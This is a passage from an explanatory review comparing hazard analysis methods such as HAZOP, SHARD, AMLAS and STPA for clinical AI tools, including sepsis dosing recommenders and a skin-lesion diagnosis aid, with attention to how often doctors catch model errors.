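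Patients with several hazardous recommendations would be at greater risk. If a patient has three, and doctors have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If all 80 affected patients had three, about 22 would receive at least one hazardous dose, compared with 8 if each had only one. The published counts are not enough to determine which figure is closer.

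The more serious difficulty is in choosing the catch rate. The correct calculation is:

share of patients reached = P(model errs) × P(doctor misses the error, given that the model has erred)

The second probability, that the doctor misses the model's error, has to be measured in situations where this model errs. A hospital might instead measure how often doctors miss errors in a simulation, or how often they choose a bad dose by themselves, and multiply the model's error rate by that figure. This works only if doctors are no more likely to fail in the cases where the model fails than in other cases.

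Suppose doctors in a simulation stop 90% of planted errors, so the hospital expects 8 of the 80 hazardous doses to reach patients. But 20 of the 80 result from an incorrect laboratory value that the doctor also reads, and doctors stop only 10% of those, so 18 reach patients. Doctors stop 90% of the other 60, so 6 more reach patients. The total is 24, three times the hospital's estimate, even though the simulation measured the catch rate for planted errors correctly. The same problem arises with any mistake the model has learned from clinicians.

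In their simulation, Festor and colleagues checked whether doctors whose first dose was far from the group's average were more likely to accept unsafe advice, and found no significant correlation. But the researchers had invented the unsafe doses and given the doctors accurate charts, so they didn't test what happens when the advice and the doctor rely on the same faulty information. A better test would put the same wrong blood result in the model's input and on the doctor's chart, then count how many doctors questioned it.

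A hospital using the commit-first workflow could also check its records for the dose the doctor chose before seeing each recommendation that reviewers later judged hazardous. If those doses were often wrong in the same direction as the recommendations, the hospital should not treat the doctor as an independent check for those patients.

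## What do other hazard analysis methods find in similar tools?

Researchers using other methods have found hazards that the HAZOP studies missed or did not test, but have missed others that those studies included. For another sepsis model, clinical experts listed four kinds of unsafe dose, such as leaving a patient with very low blood pressure untreated, but did not list sudden changes in dose. For a tool that helps diagnose skin lesions, safety analysts considered clinicians who reject good advice, which the sepsis worksheets omit, but excluded faults in the training data.

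### Four unsafe decisions chosen by experts

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues assessed the AI Clinician, which also uses reinforcement learning to recommend fluid and vasopressor doses. They used AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Jia also led the SHARD study of sepsis dosing, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

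The team took its hazards from published research and expert opinion instead of guidewords. It looked for situations where a patient was probably getting too little or too much of either treatment, and clinicians refined the definitions over several rounds. The definitions below use mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) and central venous pressure (a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation), both in millimetres of mercury. The last column shows how often clinicians made the unsafe decision when a patient was in that condition.

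| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Clinicians' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure of 55 or less and venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
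| D | Arterial pressure of 75 or more, venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid per hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

The 53.7% in scenario A is not an error rate. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have tolerated it in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably near the end of life, although the team tried to exclude them. In scenario B, a doctor may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. Other cases could be mistakes, such as leaving a very ill patient on a high dose after their blood pressure had recovered. The records don't show which explanation applies.

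The team then retrained the model. The original reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. The new reward also subtracted 30 points whenever the clinician's recorded decision matched one of the four scenarios. The team found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the model's recommendations. They applied the same penalty to all four scenarios, so it doesn't reflect how dangerous each one is.

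This penalty depends on the decision in the record, so it directly lowers the score the model learns for that decision. That should make it easier to learn from than the SHARD team's penalty, which depends on the model's top-scoring choice. The thousands of examples of the unsafe decisions in the records also help.

| Source of the decisions | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Share |
|---|---|---|
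| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Modified model | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The modified model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but only about 6% fewer than the original model. Festor, Jia and colleagues call these decisions "obviously" dangerous and say that developers must explicitly teach the model to avoid them. The modified model still recommends almost 19,000 of them, so it has not learned to avoid them very well. As with sudden changes, a software rule could block them all, but it would also block the few that suit an unusual patient.

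About 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions fall under scenario A, so the totals mostly measure untreated low blood pressure. The totals also come from the model's training data, which makes them weaker evidence than the SHARD study's test on 2,160 separate patients. But the AI Clinician study was more careful about thresholds than the SHARD study, which counted sudden changes at only one. Because doctors don't agree on exact limits for low and high blood pressure, the AI Clinician team compared the original model with clinicians across a range of limits. The model made fewer unsafe decisions in every scenario except C, where the difference was not statistically significant.

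The retrained AI Clinician also appears to have kept most of its expected benefit. Its estimated score was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original model and 0 for the clinicians. Part of the drop comes from the new penalties. In the SHARD study, the safer model kept only about a quarter of the original's advantage. The two studies used different rewards, so their figures are not directly comparable.

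### Single doses and changes in dose

The expert list and the guideword list overlap less than one might expect for two tools that do the same job.

| Hazard | SHARD study | AI Clinician study |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Named, but not tested | Counted (scenario A) |
| Too much vasopressor | Named, but not tested | Counted (scenario B) |
| Too little or too much fluid | Outside the published analysis | Counted (scenarios C and D) |
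| Sudden change in vasopressor dose | Counted | Not listed |
| Treatment given late | Named, but not tested | Not listed separately |
| Errors by staff, faulty equipment and wrong data | Named as causes | Not listed |

Each test would miss errors that the other would catch. Suppose a patient with an arterial pressure of 70 is receiving no vasopressor, and the model recommends 0.786. This sudden change doesn't match scenario B because the patient's blood pressure is not high. Now suppose a patient with a pressure of 50 has received no treatment for four hours, and the model again recommends none. This matches scenario A, but a count of sudden changes would miss it because the dose has stayed the same.

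The experts may have overlooked sudden changes because they were looking for overdoses and underdoses, which they could define from the patient's condition and the dose at one moment. The difference may not be due to guidewords, though, since the SHARD team's earlier technical paper discusses sudden changes without mentioning SHARD.

The teams also judged the model against different standards. The SHARD team's main requirement was that sudden changes should be close to clinicians' practice. A similar requirement for scenario A would accept a model that left 53.7% of these patients untreated, because clinicians did the same. The expert rule counts every such decision as unsafe, so it can show that a model is safer than current practice, but it also counts sensible exceptions as errors.

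A team could combine the two approaches. For example, it could define a sudden increase as unsafe unless the patient's blood pressure had recently fallen by a certain amount. The hazard would come from the guideword list, and the exception would take account of the patient's condition, as the expert scenarios do.

### AMLAS needs a list of hazards first

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developers produce evidence and part of the argument for the safety case. Before they start, they need safety requirements for the whole system, including the people who use it. They could derive these from a HAZOP, expert opinion or another source, so AMLAS is not an alternative to HAZOP.

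Developers may not do this preliminary work thoroughly. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Laher, Brackstone and colleagues held workshops with the manufacturers of two tools, one that acts as a second reader of mammograms and one that predicts which patients will need unplanned care. Both manufacturers understood the need to consider the whole system, but in practice they judged safety mainly from performance figures such as the number of missed cases. Neither explicitly derived the model's requirements from those of the wider system. Laher and colleagues warn that these figures can be misleading if they are not specific enough, for example if different types of patient need different measures.

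They also found that AMLAS needed clearer guidance on when to involve clinicians and had no stages for monitoring a tool after deployment. Two manufacturers are a very small sample, but these gaps are relevant to the sepsis tools. The AI Clinician study did not cover deployment, so it did not examine whether doctors would catch the unsafe recommendations that remained.

### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how people and machines control a process. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the controllers (the people, organisations or programs that direct something), their actions, and the feedback they get about the results. For each action, they consider whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to carry it out, to do it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too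 soon or continue it too long. An action that would be dangerous in any of these ways is called an "unsafe control action". Finally, they work out "loss scenarios", which explain how each unsafe control action could happen.

For example, a doctor adjusts a patient's vasopressor dose using blood pressure as feedback. If the screen shows an hour-old reading, the doctor may raise a dose that should be lowered. The delay in feedback creates this hazard even though no equipment has broken and the doctor has responded sensibly to the number on the screen.

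Most of STPA's prompts closely resemble SHARD's "omission", "commission", "early" and "late". SHARD has no separate guideword for duration, which could matter for an infusion that continues after a patient has recovered. A bigger difference is that STPA analysts have to include feedback in their diagram. For the sepsis workflow, they would need to show how the patient's response to one dose reaches the doctor and the model before the next.

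Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, used STPA to analyse a tool under development in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it. The clinician makes the final decision, but if a hospital requires doctors to use the tool, its alarms constrain their decisions, and Rismani and colleagues would then treat the tool as a controller. The same could happen to a dosing recommender, with no change to its software, if a hospital made doctors justify every override, because they would be less free to reject its advice.

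Their analysis also covered the people who collect and process the training data, so STPA can cover more than what happens at the bedside. The lead author did the STPA alone, drawing on a meeting with the developers and a published paper, then checked the hazards against other research and with experts. The SHARD study, by contrast, had an intensive care consultant on the team throughout.

### Unsafe interactions in computer-aided diagnosis

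Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to a system that gives a clinician a diagnosis and an explanation. The clinician checks the diagnosis and makes the final decision, and can ask the system for clarification. They found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios, and used these to derive six design guidelines and a prototype screen.

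| Unsafe interaction | Guideline | Feature on the prototype screen |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician misunderstands an unclear or incomplete explanation | Make explanations clear and clinically relevant | Organised panels and a short summary written by a language model |
| The system gives a misleading or late diagnosis | Show the system's status and confidence | A progress indicator and a confidence score |
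| The clinician doesn't get the clarification they need | Let clinicians ask for more explanation | Buttons and prompts for further questions |
| The clinician accepts a diagnosis without checking it, or disregards the system's advice | Encourage an appropriate level of trust | Reminders to check and reflect |
| Different explanations conflict | Point out disagreements | A score for how well the explanations agree |
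| The clinician is overloaded and reviews the output poorly | Reduce mental effort | A simple layout with details on request |

Hagiwara and colleagues' STPA study considers clinicians who disregard advice, which the sepsis worksheets do not. But the team had already named automation bias and aversion to algorithms as hazards in the first step, before examining any control actions, so the study doesn't show that STPA is better at discovering these problems. The study's safety constraints can also be vague. One is that the clinician "must avoid algorithm aversion", which is at least as hard to test as the SHARD team's requirement for "sufficient" inputs.

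The validation did not involve clinicians. The team ran an image-recognition model on 40 pictures of moles and melanomas and compared the results of different explanation techniques. It expected disagreement between techniques to identify cases that needed more careful review. Two of the techniques highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the diagnosis. The team measured their agreement as:

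overlap = area highlighted by both / area highlighted by either

The average overlap was only 0.13. Two other techniques, which estimate how much each visual concept contributed to the diagnosis, agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70.

The overlap score would make a poor warning because almost every picture would trigger it. Hagiwara and colleagues treat 0.4 or less as low agreement, but the average score is 0.13, with a variance of 0.01. Clinicians would soon learn to ignore the warning. In the team's example, the system misidentifies an unusual mole as a melanoma with high confidence, and a "low" score of 0.363 prompts the clinician to look again. If this is the same overlap measure, that score is almost three times the average, so the explanations agreed unusually well even though the diagnosis was wrong.

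It would be useful to know whether the model was wrong more often when its explanations disagreed, but the team did not report this. The team acknowledges that several techniques can agree on an explanation of a wrong diagnosis, and it plans studies with clinicians.

### Is the criticism of HAZOP fair?

Hagiwara and colleagues argue that HAZOP and SHARD studies tend to focus on faults in the AI and pay too little attention to how clinicians interpret and trust its advice. They rate how explicitly each method represents the interaction between people and AI. STPA gets the highest rating ("explicit"), HAZOP and SHARD get "moderate", and AMLAS gets "minimal".

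The examples they cite don't support a general criticism of HAZOP. One concerns perception in autonomous systems, and the other, the beta-blocker study, did not analyse a decision-support tool. They don't cite the SHARD study of sepsis dosing, which does cover automation bias.

Some of the criticism does apply to that study, which relies on interpretability as a barrier without considering that a doctor might misunderstand an explanation. But this gap comes from how the team used SHARD, and another team could fill it by making "doctor reads the explanation" a node.

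STPA analysts can leave similar gaps. Hagiwara and colleagues excluded data quality and algorithm failures to concentrate on the clinician. Their analysis would therefore not identify that an ethnic group was missing from the training data, which was one of the main findings of the diabetes HAZOP. The diabetes team had no node for the clinician. The hazards each team found depended heavily on where it set the boundary of the study.

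### No direct comparison

No published trial appears to have applied both HAZOP and another method to the same decision-support tool. Comparing the existing studies can reveal hazards that one team covered and another did not, but it can't show which method is better, because the tools, analysts and aims all differed.

The closest comparisons concern robots. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* applies both SHARD and STPA to a robot that holds patients in position for breast imaging, and records which analysis led to each of 27 new or revised safety requirements. Thirteen came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both. SHARD's higher total is not evidence that it works better, because the team used it for the whole process and limited STPA to mistakes by radiographers and patients. The team also did the SHARD analysis first and did not repeat the technical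 faults it had found in the STPA analysis.

In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) divided the work similarly, using SHARD for the robot's operation and STPA for human actions. This division could suit a decision-support tool, but neither study shows what would happen if each method covered the whole system.

Researchers disagree about whether HAZOP or STPA is preferable. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain, while *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes STPA as "arguably more effective" for complex systems. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways each part can fail. In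 the experiment, which involved 21 students in Stuttgart, STPA was more effective at identifying software safety requirements but took longer. The experiment did not include HAZOP, and students may not work like experienced safety engineers.

Even a direct trial would need a way to judge the results. A longer list of hazards may contain more trivial or repeated items, and nobody has a complete list to check it against. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts predicted with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime. This would take years for a new clinical tool, and some serious hazards might never occur in that time.

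A trial would also need more than one team for each method, because two teams can produce different lists even when following the same procedure. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had two hospital teams carry out separate FMEAs on the use of the same two antibiotics, then checked the results in several ways, including against the hospital's incident reports. A similar trial of HAZOP and STPA could give several teams the same description of a dosing recommender and equal time. If two HAZOP teams' lists differed from each other as much as from the STPA teams' lists, the choice of analysts would matter at least as much as the choice of method.
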